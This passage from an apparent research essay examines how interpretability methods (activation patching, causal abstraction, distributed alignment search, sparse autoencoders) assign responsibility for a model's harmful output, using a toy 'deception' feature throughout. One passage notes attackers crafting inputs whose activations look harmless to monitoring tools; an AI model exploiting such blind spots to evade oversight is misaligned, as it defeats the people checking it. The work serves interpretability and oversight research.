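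In the example, suppose the deception feature has the direction (1, 0) and a second feature, for role-play, has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The investigators read each feature by taking its dot product with the activation (3, 4), which gives 3 for deception and 5 for role-play. Zeroing the first coordinate removes the deception reading but also lowers the role-play reading to 3.2. If role-play also contributes to the harm, the investigators have changed two causes at once and can't attribute the result to deception alone.

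They could compensate by moving A to (0, 6.25), where the deception reading is 0 and the role-play reading is still 5. The sum is then 7.25, or 6.25 with B at 0, and the output is harmful either way. This cleaner intervention therefore lowers A's score from 1 to 0. But if a third feature has the direction (0, 1), its reading must also stay at 4. The only activation with readings of 5 for role-play and 4 for the third feature is the original (3, 4), so nobody can change deception alone. The same obstacle arises in a real autoencoder, which usually has many more latents than the activation has dimensions.

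The model may not have represented deception here at all. The activation (3, 4) is exactly five times the role-play direction, so it could represent only role-play, and the deception reading of 3 could come from the overlap between the two directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that intervening on a latent may alter additional behaviours, even if the latent detects deception well.

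Philosophers have argued about a related difficulty with minds and brains. On a common view, a mental state depends on a physical brain state without being identical to it. Baumgartner, in *Interventionism and Epiphenomenalism*, argues that this view is incompatible with Woodward's account of causation, because nobody can change a mental state while holding fixed the brain state it depends on. Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that arguments of this kind rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed.

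His reply helps with part of the problem in networks. An investigator shouldn't try to remove a feature while freezing the neurons that carry it, because removing the feature means changing those neurons. But role-play is a separate feature that uses the same neurons and could affect the answer independently, so Woodward's requirement to leave other causes unchanged still applies to it.

### Exact interventions, ambiguous descriptions

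The computation is still precise. Once an investigator specifies (0, 4), the program runs and the harm condition returns yes or no. Calculating the degree of responsibility requires only a list of permitted values, and with that list it always gives a definite score.

Activation edits are more precisely specified than the diet in the cholesterol case. A doctor prescribes a diet, and the patient's body determines the mix of HDL and LDL. Someone who edits an activation has to give every coordinate a value, even if only by leaving it alone, so the edit itself is unambiguous. The ambiguity comes from choosing a vector to match a description such as "no deception". It returns when someone reports the result for one vector as the effect of removing deception.

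Ko's query avoids the first step by specifying the counterfactual value $x'$. The query's realizability condition doesn't narrow the choice to one value, because all three honest activations came from real inputs. Replacing A's activation with (2, 1) or (0, 2) prevents the harm, but replacing it with (1, 5) does not, even if B is at 0. Whether a replacement is realistic is a separate question from whether it matches the description. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) warns that unrealistic replacements may also activate dormant circuits.

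Woodward's treatment of impossible interventions supports the same distinction. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but any physical process that changed its pull might also disturb the tides directly. Woodward accepts the causal claim anyway, because Newton's theory implies a definite result for the tides if the pull changed. "Being a raven causes blackness" is different, because nobody has a coherent idea of what turning a raven into a kitten would involve. Philosophers who find that claim unclear would replace it with one about the genes and biochemical pathways that produce the pigment.

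Setting an activation to (0, 4) is like changing the moon's pull, because the network's equations determine what follows. "Not representing deception" is less clear, since it could mean many different changes. Investigators can replace this unclear claim with one about a specified vector, just as those philosophers replace the unclear claim about the raven.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, they describe claims about what a model would have output for the same prompt under a different intervention as "largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". This seems too strong when the vector is fully specified and the random seed is saved, because rerunning the network verifies the claim. Their own example also suggests that it is too strong. In the example, a prompt got a model to comply with a harmful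 request, and they accept that evidence about that one run could show that a particular change would have caused a refusal.

Joshi and colleagues' warning is much more convincing for concepts. They argue that if adding a direction to the activations makes a model refuse, researchers have found a way to control refusal but have not shown that the model has an internal variable for it, because the direction may mix several concepts or exploit a shortcut. They examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as saying more than the methods had established. They add that to show a component was necessary for an output, researchers must state what else they held fixed. The contingency listed with a responsibility score already provides this statement.

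### When a description is good enough

A description that fits several vectors is harmless if they all give the same result. Huang (2026), in *A Unified Theory of Scale*, proves when this happens for averages in linear models. The paper is about maps, where an average might be a district's mean income, but the condition applies to any linear system.

Suppose the investigators measure a property by the average of A's two coordinates, which is 3.5, and ask what would happen if it were 2.5. They could change (3, 4) to (2, 3), (1, 4) or (3, 2). If the output is $a_1 + a_2$, it falls by 2 in every case. If it is $2a_1 + a_2$, it falls by 3, 4 or 2. Huang shows that setting an average has a well-defined effect exactly when every permitted direction of change has the same effect. Restricting the permitted changes can therefore make the effect well-defined. For example, if both coordinates have to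 move by the same amount, only (2, 3) remains, and $2a_1 + a_2$ falls by 3.

*Lost in Aggregation* (2026) identifies a further choice in how to intervene on a total. The intervention could fix each component and cut it off from its usual causes, or enforce only the total and let the components keep responding to those causes. This choice matters for a chatbot's answer because the answer takes many steps. At every token, an investigator could hold the whole vector at (0, 4), or hold only the first coordinate at 0 and let the network recompute the second. Both count as removing deception throughout the answer, but they can lead to different text.

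Another approach defines the variable by its effects. *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems* (2015) groups detailed states together if they have the same effect on the outcome, so it doesn't matter which member of a group an intervention produces. With B at 1, A's activations fall into two groups, those whose coordinates add up to at least 5 and those whose coordinates add up to less. Moving A from one group to the other has a definite effect on the harm. But the deceptive activation (3, 4) is now in the same group as the honest activation (1, 5), so the well-defined cause that the investigators have found isn't deception.

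It is an open question whether familiar concepts often meet such conditions. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) doubts that even a weak valid consistency condition is easy to find for large-scale variables in everyday life, whose effects depend heavily on how someone changes them. In a network, investigators can at least test this directly by trying several vectors that fit the description and seeing whether the verdict changes.

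### Whether a network has causal parts

Some critics doubt that a network has separate causal parts to replace, which would be a deeper problem than choosing a replacement value. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* recounts how researchers largely abandoned the idea that each representation has its own location, and notes that this affects what an ablation can show. A network's performance tends to decline gradually as parts of it are damaged, so a small decline after one ablation doesn't prove that the removed neurons were irrelevant.

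The critics also argue that a network can produce the same behaviour through many different activation patterns. Attackers have found inputs that make models give harmful answers while the models' activations look harmless to monitoring tools. If deception can take many forms inside a network, removing one form doesn't necessarily remove deception, and an investigator can't easily tell whether another has taken its place.

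Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, accept part of this criticism but still defend the search for mechanisms. They reject the idea that there is one true way to divide a network. Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without treating one level as the only real one. A neuron's firing can be a simple step in one explanation, while another explains the firing itself in terms of ion channels. On this view, researchers should judge a division of a network by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention for the purpose at hand.

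This is a good answer to the complaint that networks have no natural parts, since someone had to choose the variables in the forest fire example too. It doesn't answer the complaint about many patterns, which is a factual claim that may be true of only some behaviours.

Williams and colleagues also separate two meanings of "feature": the internal state that carries information, which philosophers call the vehicle, and what that state is about, which they call the content. An intervention acts on a vehicle, but the counterfactual "had the model not represented deception" is about content. To test that counterfactual by intervening, an investigator needs evidence that the vehicle carried that content in this run and that no other vehicle also carried it.

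### Declaring the choices

The objection doesn't affect the mathematics of the score, but it rules out an unqualified verdict such as "deception was half responsible for the answer". In the example, the investigators could defend the narrower claim that unit A has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 for the harmful output if its first coordinate changes to its average over three honest answers, its second coordinate stays the same, and B can be switched to 0. Anyone with the weights could check this claim, and an investigator who prefers the nearest honest activation could explain why and report a degree of 0 instead.

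*Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models* (2021) makes such a declaration part of the model by requiring modellers to state how they carry out each high-level intervention at the lower level. For cholesterol, they might allow only a set of diets with similar effects on LDL and HDL. Investigators of a network could likewise list the vectors they accept as "no deception" and report the score for each. If the scores agree, "no deception" was a good enough description for that harm. If they range from 0 to 1, as they do for unit A, Spirtes and Scheines's advice to report the whole range applies.

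The timing of the declaration also matters, particularly if a company is investigating its own model. Huang shows how much freedom people gain by choosing after seeing the data. In one simulation, two quantities had a correlation of 0.35 across 400 small areas, but different ways of grouping those areas into 20 connected zones gave correlations between the zone averages from −0.95 to 1.00. A company that picks its replacement values after seeing the scores has similar freedom, and in the example it could clear unit A entirely by choosing (1, 5). Requiring the company to fix its rule for choosing replacements before running any of them would limit this freedom.

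## Which units can bear responsibility

Even with a fixed rule for choosing replacement values, investigators must still decide what counts as a unit. In the three-unit network, with activations of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 and a harm threshold of 1, each unit has a degree of responsibility of 1/2 if only zeroing is allowed. Dividing the same network into different units changes these scores, even if the input, threshold and rule stay the same.

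### One network, divided in different ways

Suppose each large unit is split into two units with activations of 0.45 each. An engineer could do this in a real network by copying a neuron and halving the outgoing weights of both copies, without changing the output on any input. Zeroing any two of the five units now leaves a sum of at least 1.2, and zeroing any three leaves at most 0.9. A unit therefore becomes decisive only after two others have changed, so every score falls from 1/2 to 1/3, including that of the small unit, which was not split.

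The activation can be divided among many more units. If 2,100 units have activations of 0.001 each, the total is still 2.1, and the output stays harmful while at least 1,000 of them are active. An investigator has to zero 1,100 units before zeroing one more makes the output harmless, so each unit scores 1/1101. A company could truthfully report that no unit scored above 0.001, although the harm is the same as before.

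Chockler and Halpern's weighted score handles this better. With activations as weights, the three original units score 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. When the two large units are halved, each half scores 0.375 and the small unit still scores 0.25, because the lightest set of units that prevents the harm weighs 1.2 both before and after.

Weights don't help with a second kind of change, which leaves every neuron alone and describes the network in different coordinates. Let $u_1$ and $u_2$ be the activations of the large units, and replace them with their scaled sum and difference:

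$$s = \frac{u_1 + u_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad d = \frac{u_1 - u_2}{\sqrt{2}}$$

This is a rotation by 45 degrees. $s$ and $d$ determine $u_1$ and $u_2$, so the computation is unchanged. The value of $s$ is about 1.27, and $d$ is 0. Zeroing $s$ leaves a total of only 0.3, so $s$ is a but-for cause and scores 1. Zeroing $d$ changes nothing, so $d$ scores 0. The small unit previously scored 1/2 because it became decisive once one large unit was off. Zeroing $s$ now removes the harm by itself, so that contingency is no longer available and the small unit's score drops to 0.

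A much smaller rotation is enough. After a rotation by an angle $\theta$, the two new coordinates contribute $0.9(1 + \sin 2\theta)$ and $0.9(1 - \sin 2\theta)$ to the sum. At 7 degrees, they contribute 1.12 and 0.68. Zeroing the first coordinate leaves a sum of 0.98, just below the threshold, so that coordinate scores 1 and everything else scores 0.

| Division of the network | Large units | Small unit |
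|---|---|---|
| Original units | 1/2 each | 1/2 |
| Large units halved | 1/3 for each half | 1/3 |
| 2,100 equal units | 1/1101 each | 1/1101 for each part |
| Large units rotated by 7 or 45 degrees | 1 and 0 | 0 |

Effect sizes are more stable in this example. Zeroing the small unit lowers the sum by 0.3 whether its neighbours are left whole, split in half or rotated, and the effects of a unit's two halves add up to the effect of the whole unit. Shapley values are not stable, since splitting each large unit in half lowers the small unit's share of the harm from 1/3 to 1/5.

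There is a fair case for treating the neurons in a feed-forward layer as natural units, because a function such as ReLU acts on each neuron separately and would give different results in rotated coordinates. The case is weaker for individual coordinates of the residual stream, which other components read through weight matrices. If we ignore normalisation steps, an engineer could rotate the whole stream, adjust those matrices to match and get the same outputs.

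### Responsibility for high-level variables

It is better to assign responsibility to the variables of the algorithm that the network carries out. If an accounting program charges too much tax, a programmer blames the stored tax rate, no matter how many memory cells hold it. Similarly, people investigating the painkiller answer might blame a variable such as "maximum safe dose", however many neurons represent it.

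The theory of causal abstraction defines when a network carries out such an algorithm. Beckers and Halpern published an influential version in 2019, and Geiger and colleagues extended the theory in *Causal Abstraction*. Let $L$ be the low-level model, which is the network, and $H$ the high-level model, which is the algorithm. A map $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map $\omega$ translates interventions. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if

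$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(H_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every permitted intervention $i$, where $\mathrm{Run}$ means computing all the variables. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and carrying it out in the algorithm. Beckers and Halpern's stricter version, constructive abstraction, also requires each high-level variable to have its own group of neurons, with no overlap between groups.

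*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) illustrates this with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. The natural algorithm has a variable $B_1$ for whether the first pair matches, a variable $B_2$ for the second, and an answer $C$ that is "yes" when $B_1 = B_2$. A network could compute $B_1$ with two neurons, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$, which are equal exactly when the first pair's objects, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are the same. $B_1$ is therefore represented by the two neurons together, not by either one alone.

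Suppose "yes" is the harmful answer and both pairs match. Changing $B_1$ alone would change the answer to "no", so $B_1$ scores 1, and so does $B_2$. Splitting the underlying neurons would not affect these scores.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own group of neurons, so Geiger and colleagues let investigators translate the network into new coordinates and then group those coordinates. This makes the theory fit distributed representations, but it brings back the freedom that caused trouble with $s$ and $d$. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a second model of the matching task. It keeps the first variable, renamed $D_1$, but replaces $B_2$ with $D_2$, which compares all four objects at once. The answer is a copy of $D_2$. Each model can be translated exactly into the other. Changing $D_1$ has no effect on the answer, so $D_1$ scores 0, even though $B_1$ scored 1 for recording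 the same fact about the same objects.

The two models give the same results under interventions only if the interventions are translated too. Setting $B_1$ to 1 corresponds to setting $D_1$ to 1 and rewriting the equation for $D_2$ so that it depends only on the second pair. An investigator who prefers the first model has to explain why the score should use that model's interventions.

### Distributed alignment search

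Experiments could provide that explanation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced distributed alignment search, which starts from a proposed algorithm and looks for coordinates in which the network behaves like it. Their smallest example is a network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1:

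$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2$$

The output is "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ is greater than 1.8. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then checks that both are 1. We can test whether $h_1$ holds the first input by running the network on the base input (0, 1) and replacing $h_1$ with its value on a source input, (1, 1). In the algorithm, both variables are now 1 and the answer is "true". In the network, $h_1$ becomes 0.60 and $h_2$ stays at 0.94. The total is 1.54 and the answer is "false", so $h_1$ is not the variable that stores the first input.

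But the weights have only rotated the inputs by 20 degrees. If the experimenter rotates the activations back, the first coordinate equals the first input, and exchanging that coordinate gives "true", as the algorithm predicts. The general formula for this exchange is

$$h' = R^{-1}\big[(I - P)\,R\,h_{\text{base}} + P\,R\,h_{\text{source}}\big]$$

where $h_{\text{base}}$ and $h_{\text{source}}$ are the activations on the two inputs and $R$ is the rotation. $P$ keeps the coordinates that stand for the variable and sets the others to zero, while $I - P$ does the reverse. The new activation $h'$ therefore takes the variable from the source input and everything else from the base input.

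Distributed alignment search learns $R$ by gradient descent. For many pairs of inputs, it compares the network's answer after the exchange with the algorithm's answer after the same exchange, and adjusts the rotation, but not the network's weights, to reduce the disagreement. In the original method, the experimenter must find by trial and error how many coordinates a variable needs. A later version in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) learns this number too.

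The method's score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of exchanges after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer. Geiger, Wu and colleagues gave the matching task to a network with 16 neurons per layer, and the two-variable algorithm reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer. The best alignment with groups of whole neurons reached 0.73. In the third layer, the two-variable algorithm's accuracy was only 0.50, about what guessing would give, so the variables were available in the first layer but not in the third.

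A second experiment shows how a perfect score can mislead. Geiger, Wu and colleagues studied a language model that judged whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a perfect alignment for a variable that records whether the first word implies the second. But they could divide the variable's coordinates into two parts that represented the two words separately, with an accuracy of 0.98, so the coordinates actually recorded the words and not the implication. An investigator who attributed a wrong answer to the model's judgement that one word implied the other would have named a variable that the model may not have computed at that point. In the matching task, the same attempt to divide the coordinates failed, which suggests that the network did represent sameness itself.

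This method's accuracy is an average over exchanges, so an algorithm that is right in 97% of them could still be wrong about the incident under investigation. The method also sets aside some coordinates for activity that the algorithm ignores, which *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* describes as functionally irrelevant. If that activity did contribute to the harmful answer, a score calculated from the algorithm alone would not reflect it. Investigators should therefore repeat the exchanges on the incident, including the combinations that the responsibility score uses as contingencies.

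### When any algorithm fits

Rotations are a small subset of the reversible maps that someone could use. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if investigators may use any of them, however complicated. They prove that every algorithm for a task can then be perfectly aligned with every network that solves it, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, as strings of text can.
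- No layer loses information about the input.
- In every layer, some activation produces each possible output.
- The network is large enough for the steps of the algorithm to fit into it in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions matter most. If an activation still identifies the whole input, a complicated enough map can calculate any intermediate value from it, even if the network never does. And if each output has some activation that produces it, the map can translate every intervention into an activation that leads to the answer the algorithm requires. The map then contains the algorithm, and the network only has to supply the input and the output.

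Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps, using reversible neural networks. On the matching task, the differences between layers disappeared, and the two algorithms that compare pairs reached nearly perfect accuracy in every layer. Accuracy exceeded 80% even in a network with random weights, which cannot do the task.

They then tested language models on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The proposed algorithm has a variable for the order in which the names appear. Of the four sizes of Pythia, a family of open models, only the two larger ones learned the task. They could nevertheless align the algorithm with all four, and the alignment was perfect when the weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most powerful map gave nearly perfect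 accuracy before, at and after that point.

Responsibility scores would be useless if investigators accepted any highly accurate map between a network and an algorithm. They could choose an algorithm in which a suitable variable scores 1, train a map to fit it, and present the map's accuracy as evidence. Highly accurate maps have also been found for random networks, which had no algorithm for the task, so accuracy alone does not show that a network uses the chosen algorithm.

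### When several explanations are correct

The problem also arises without complicated maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found thousands of conflicting explanations without rotations or trained maps, in networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

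They tested two strategies. In the first, they listed every subnetwork that connects the inputs to the output and checked whether each one computed XOR on its own. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a successful circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR. They found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 explanations in total. In the second strategy, they started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

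As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect match, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

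The choice between algorithms can change the scores. Suppose that an XOR output of 1 is harmful and the inputs are $A = 1$ and $B = 0$. Two familiar ways to compute XOR are

$$(A \text{ or } B) \text{ and not } (A \text{ and } B), \qquad (A \text{ and not } B) \text{ or } (B \text{ and not } A)$$

In the first algorithm, the two bracketed steps have the values 1 and 0, and flipping either changes the output to 0, so both steps score 1. In the second algorithm, the steps have the same values, but only flipping the first changes the output. The second step scores 0 because turning it on could never prevent the harm. If both algorithms pass every test, the tests cannot show whether one step or both steps were responsible.

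Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are tiny and that language models may behave differently, though they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear with size should explain why. They also point out that a unique explanation may be unnecessary for predicting and controlling the network. This is a good reply for an engineer, because if two groups of neurons both pass the test perfectly, exchanging either one changes the output as the algorithm predicts, so either could be a place to make a repair. It is less helpful for a court or regulator that wants to know which part was at fault, since each explanation could involve different neurons.

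### Which maps to allow

The usual response to Sutter and colleagues' theorem is to allow only linear maps, such as rotations. Their own results give this some support. In the largest Pythia model, the accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task and was close to perfect only at the end of training. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to believe the network stores the relevant features linearly. However, they say they cannot justify this preference formally, and they report that a linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model.

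Geiger, Harding and Icard report that nobody has yet found a causal variable that a large pretrained language model represents non-linearly, although small networks that repeat sequences of symbols do use non-linear representations. The restriction may therefore exclude little that matters in practice, but it doesn't make responsibility scores unique. The 7-degree rotation that changed the three scores from 1/2 each to 1, 0 and 0 is linear, and both descriptions of that network are exact. Méloux and colleagues found their conflicting explanations without using rotations.

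Geiger, Harding and Icard prefer instead to test whether an explanation still works on new inputs. If a child solves the matching task with shapes and faces by comparing each pair, the same algorithm should work with arrows. A map that has only memorised the right answers for particular inputs should fail on new ones. One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments fits this expectation, since the learned map had low accuracy when the training and test sentences contained different names.

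They also argue that the maps in the theorem are hard to find, and say that Sutter and colleagues could not learn them even with reversible networks of many layers. This is true of only one of the three algorithms tested on the matching task, the one that stores the first object and leaves all the comparing to the final step. The reversible networks learned nearly perfect maps for the other two. Difficulty of training is therefore a poor safeguard, and the main safeguard has to be the test on new inputs.

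This test is awkward for an incident investigation. Geiger, Harding and Icard concede that someone who wants to explain only one narrowly defined behaviour of one system at one time could hardly ask for more than a map that gives control over it. One harmful answer is such a case. Investigators could still at least avoid fitting the map to the incident by training it on similar questions, leaving out the painkiller conversation, and then checking whether it correctly predicts what happens when they intervene on that conversation.

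*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tests whether two models work in the same way without naming the algorithm they use. The test alters parts of the models that don't affect the behaviour and compares the internal representations of the resulting variants. It was tried on 600 small models that used six known methods to check whether a list was a permutation. The average similarity score was 0.43 between different methods based on sorting, but 0.01 between those methods and ones based on counting. If a small model and a large one share a method, researchers could study the small one and apply what they learn to the large one. That might help investigators choose a high-level algorithm, but it would not identify which units in the large model carried it out during the incident.

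### Autoencoder latents as units

Autoencoder latents provide a list of units without the proposed algorithm that distributed alignment search needs. Méloux and colleagues note that there is no systematic way to choose candidate algorithms, and nobody has a complete one for giving medical advice. A company can also train an autoencoder before any incident occurs, so that its investigators cannot adjust the units to suit the result.

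But latents are exposed to the splitting problem if the training penalty depends only on their total activity. Suppose one latent with activity 0.9 represents a feature. Two latents with the same direction and an activity of 0.45 each would give the same reconstruction and penalty, so training would not favor either arrangement. This is the halving that lowered every score from 1/2 to 1/3. Limiting the number of active latents discourages such duplicates, but someone still has to choose the limit and the total number of latents.

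A further problem is that the scores can depend on how investigators treat the autoencoder's reconstruction error. In the three-unit network, suppose that two latents each capture a contribution of 0.9 and that the remaining 0.3 is reconstruction error. If the investigators keep the error in the computation, zeroing one latent leaves a sum of 1.2, and each latent scores 1/2. If they run the network on the reconstruction alone, the sum starts at 1.8 and zeroing one latent leaves 0.9, so dropping the error doubles each latent's score to 1.

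The investigators should therefore keep the error and treat it as a separate unit. In this example it would also score 1/2, so they would know that an undescribed part of the network was as responsible as the parts they could name. Latents are still useful for finding places to intervene, as in OpenAI's latent attribution experiments, because whether a repair works doesn't depend on what the latent is called. Assigning responsibility to latents requires stronger evidence, such as similar scores from several autoencoders of different sizes.

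### One neuron or a whole head

How finely to divide a real network may depend on the network. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, published in October 2026, examined this in five language models. Each prompt contained a website's name and its IP address, and the model had to copy one of the two. The researchers ablated attention heads one at a time to find those that mattered for this task but not for control questions. Between one and nine heads per model passed all their checks.

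They then asked whether a single neuron (one number in a head's output) could stand in for these heads. They ranked the neurons by how much zeroing each one reduced the probability of the correct answer, and trained a simple detector on the best one to recognise when the model was retrieving such a record. The table gives the detectors' AUC, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0.5 for guessing. For the new data, they used trivia questions and internet records from another source, and did not retrain the detectors.

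| Model | Best neuron | Selected heads | Best neuron, new data | Selected heads, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.535 | 1.000 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.285 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.866 | 0.995 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 0.969 | 1.000 | 0.463 | 0.971 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.665 | 1.000 | 0.422 | 1.000 |

On the original data, one neuron carried nearly all of the signal in four of the five models. In Qwen3-8B, the single neuron did no better than one chosen at random, although the selected head as a whole worked perfectly. But on the new data, the single-neuron detectors fell below chance in three of the five models, while the whole-head detectors remained accurate.

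The study also found a version of the non-uniqueness problem in these larger models. A second search procedure, which ablated heads in growing groups, chose sets of heads that were just as damaging to remove as the first procedure's, but only three to five of the 20 heads in the first procedure's initial selection appeared in the second's. Ranking neurons by ablation and by how well their activations predicted the type of question gave the same top neuron only in Qwen3.5-4B.

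These results don't measure responsibility directly. A detector shows that a neuron's value contains information about the task, and the ablation effects are averages over many prompts. A neuron with a poor detector could still be decisive for one answer. But the contrast between the models is a reason not to use one size of unit for every investigation. Suppose a head's 128 output numbers contribute equally to a harmful answer, and at least half of them have to be active for the harm to occur. The head scores 1, while each number scores 1/65. In a model where one number produces the whole effect, that number and its head both score 1. Investigators can distinguish these cases by scoring both the head and its numbers, so an engineer knows whether changing one number is likely to prevent the harm.

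## Which counterfactual activations are legitimate

After choosing a head or one of its numbers to score, investigators still have to decide which other values it could have taken. In the three-unit network, the activations are again 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and the output is harmful if they add up to at least 1. The choice of alternative values alone can set every unit's score to 0, 1/2 or 1.

| Permitted replacements | What they can achieve | Score of each unit |
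|---|---|---|
| Zero | Any two units together prevent the harm, but no unit does so alone | 1/2 |
| Any real number | −0.3 for a large unit or −0.9 for the small one leaves a sum of 0.9 | 1 |
| Averages of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 | Replacing all three still leaves a sum of 1.2 | 0 |

All three rows apply the definition correctly. The second is the easiest to reject. If the units are ReLU neurons, they can't take negative values, so the scores return to 1/2. But the outputs of attention heads have no such lower bound, and a sufficiently extreme value in almost any component would change almost any output.

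To explain why this network produces the harm at all, investigators need replacement values from harmless runs. Average activations look more realistic, but they suit a different question, because the network's average state is already harmful and comparing the incident with it can't explain why the harm occurs at all.

Asiaee found a similar sensitivity in a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Asiaee swapped hidden values between images, both in the network and in a simplified version of it, and measured fidelity, or how often the two still gave the same answer. When each value had at most a 20% chance of being swapped, fidelity was between 0.94 and 0.99. At 50% it fell to 0.674, or to 0.578 with a different measure of disagreement. Asiaee recommends reporting results for several kinds of intervention, from mild to severe.

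Existing responsibility tools often use a single replacement value. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025), in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, used ReX to compare 15 image classifiers, replacing every masked pixel with 0. They acknowledge that this makes virtually every altered image off-distribution. The pixels needed to reproduce a label covered about 5% of the image for one recent classifier and 25% for an older one. They suggest that this share indicates how well a classifier copes with off-distribution images. If so, the pixel scores partly measure that ability.

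### Real values in unreal combinations

Investigators could take every replacement value from another real run, as activation patching does. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, by Satchel Grant and colleagues at Stanford, explains why the result can still be an activation that no real input produces.

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and its activations on real inputs fill a disc with centre $c$ and radius $r$. Take two of these activations, $c + u$ and $c + v$, and copy the first neuron's value from the first into the second. The patched activation is

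$$\hat h = c + (u_1, v_2), \qquad \|\hat h - c\| = \sqrt{u_1^2 + v_2^2}$$

In the worst case, $u = (r, 0)$ and $v = (0, r)$. Both original activations lie on the edge of the disc, but the patched one lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, about 41% farther out than the edge. Each of its values came from a real run, but no real run has both. If the activations fill the disc evenly and the investigator pairs them at random, the patched activation falls outside about 9% of the time (exactly $1/2 - 4/\pi^2$).

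Grant and colleagues extend the proof to any number of neurons. Patching is guaranteed to stay within the natural range only if every value of each neuron can occur with every combination of values of the others. The convex regions that meet this condition are boxes with sides parallel to the neurons' axes. In a ball, an ellipsoid or a tilted box, there is always some pair of activations that patching would combine into one outside the region.

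They also measured the problem in language models, using three common methods:

- adding the average difference between two conditions to an activation
- encoding an activation with a sparse autoencoder and rebuilding it
- exchanging variables found by distributed alignment search

Grant and colleagues used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the points in one cloud would have to move to match another. With all three methods, the altered activations were further from the natural ones than a comparable set of natural activations was. They stress that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong. The autoencoder result matters for scoring latents because the activations had shifted before anyone changed a latent. Keeping the reconstruction error in the computation avoids that shift.

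### Harmless and pernicious divergence

An unnatural activation doesn't always matter. In the three-unit network, raising unit 1 by 5 and lowering unit 2 by 5 gives the unnatural activation (5.9, −4.1, 0.3), but the sum is still 2.1, so nothing downstream changes. In general, a change $v$ has no effect on the next layer if $Wv = 0$, where $W$ is that layer's weight matrix. Grant and colleagues call such divergence harmless for many purposes, but not all. For example, it would invalidate a claim about how much unit 1 itself contributed.

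They call a divergence pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, which is a part of the network that stays inactive on real inputs but affects the output after an intervention. They demonstrate this with a small network that sorts inputs into two classes, here relabelled "safe" and "harmful". Four activations feed three neurons:

$$n_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5)$$

$$n_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5), \qquad n_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$$

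The output is safe if the three neurons' activations add up to more than 0. Real inputs produce only the first four activations in the table. The intervention adds the average safe activation minus the average harmful one, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activation | $n_1$ | $n_2$ | $n_3$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe input 1: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Safe |
| Safe input 2: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Safe |
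| Harmful input 1: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Harmful |
| Harmful input 2: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Harmful |
| Harmful input 1 after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | Safe |
| Harmful input 2 after the intervention: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | Safe |
| Average of the safe inputs: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Harmful |

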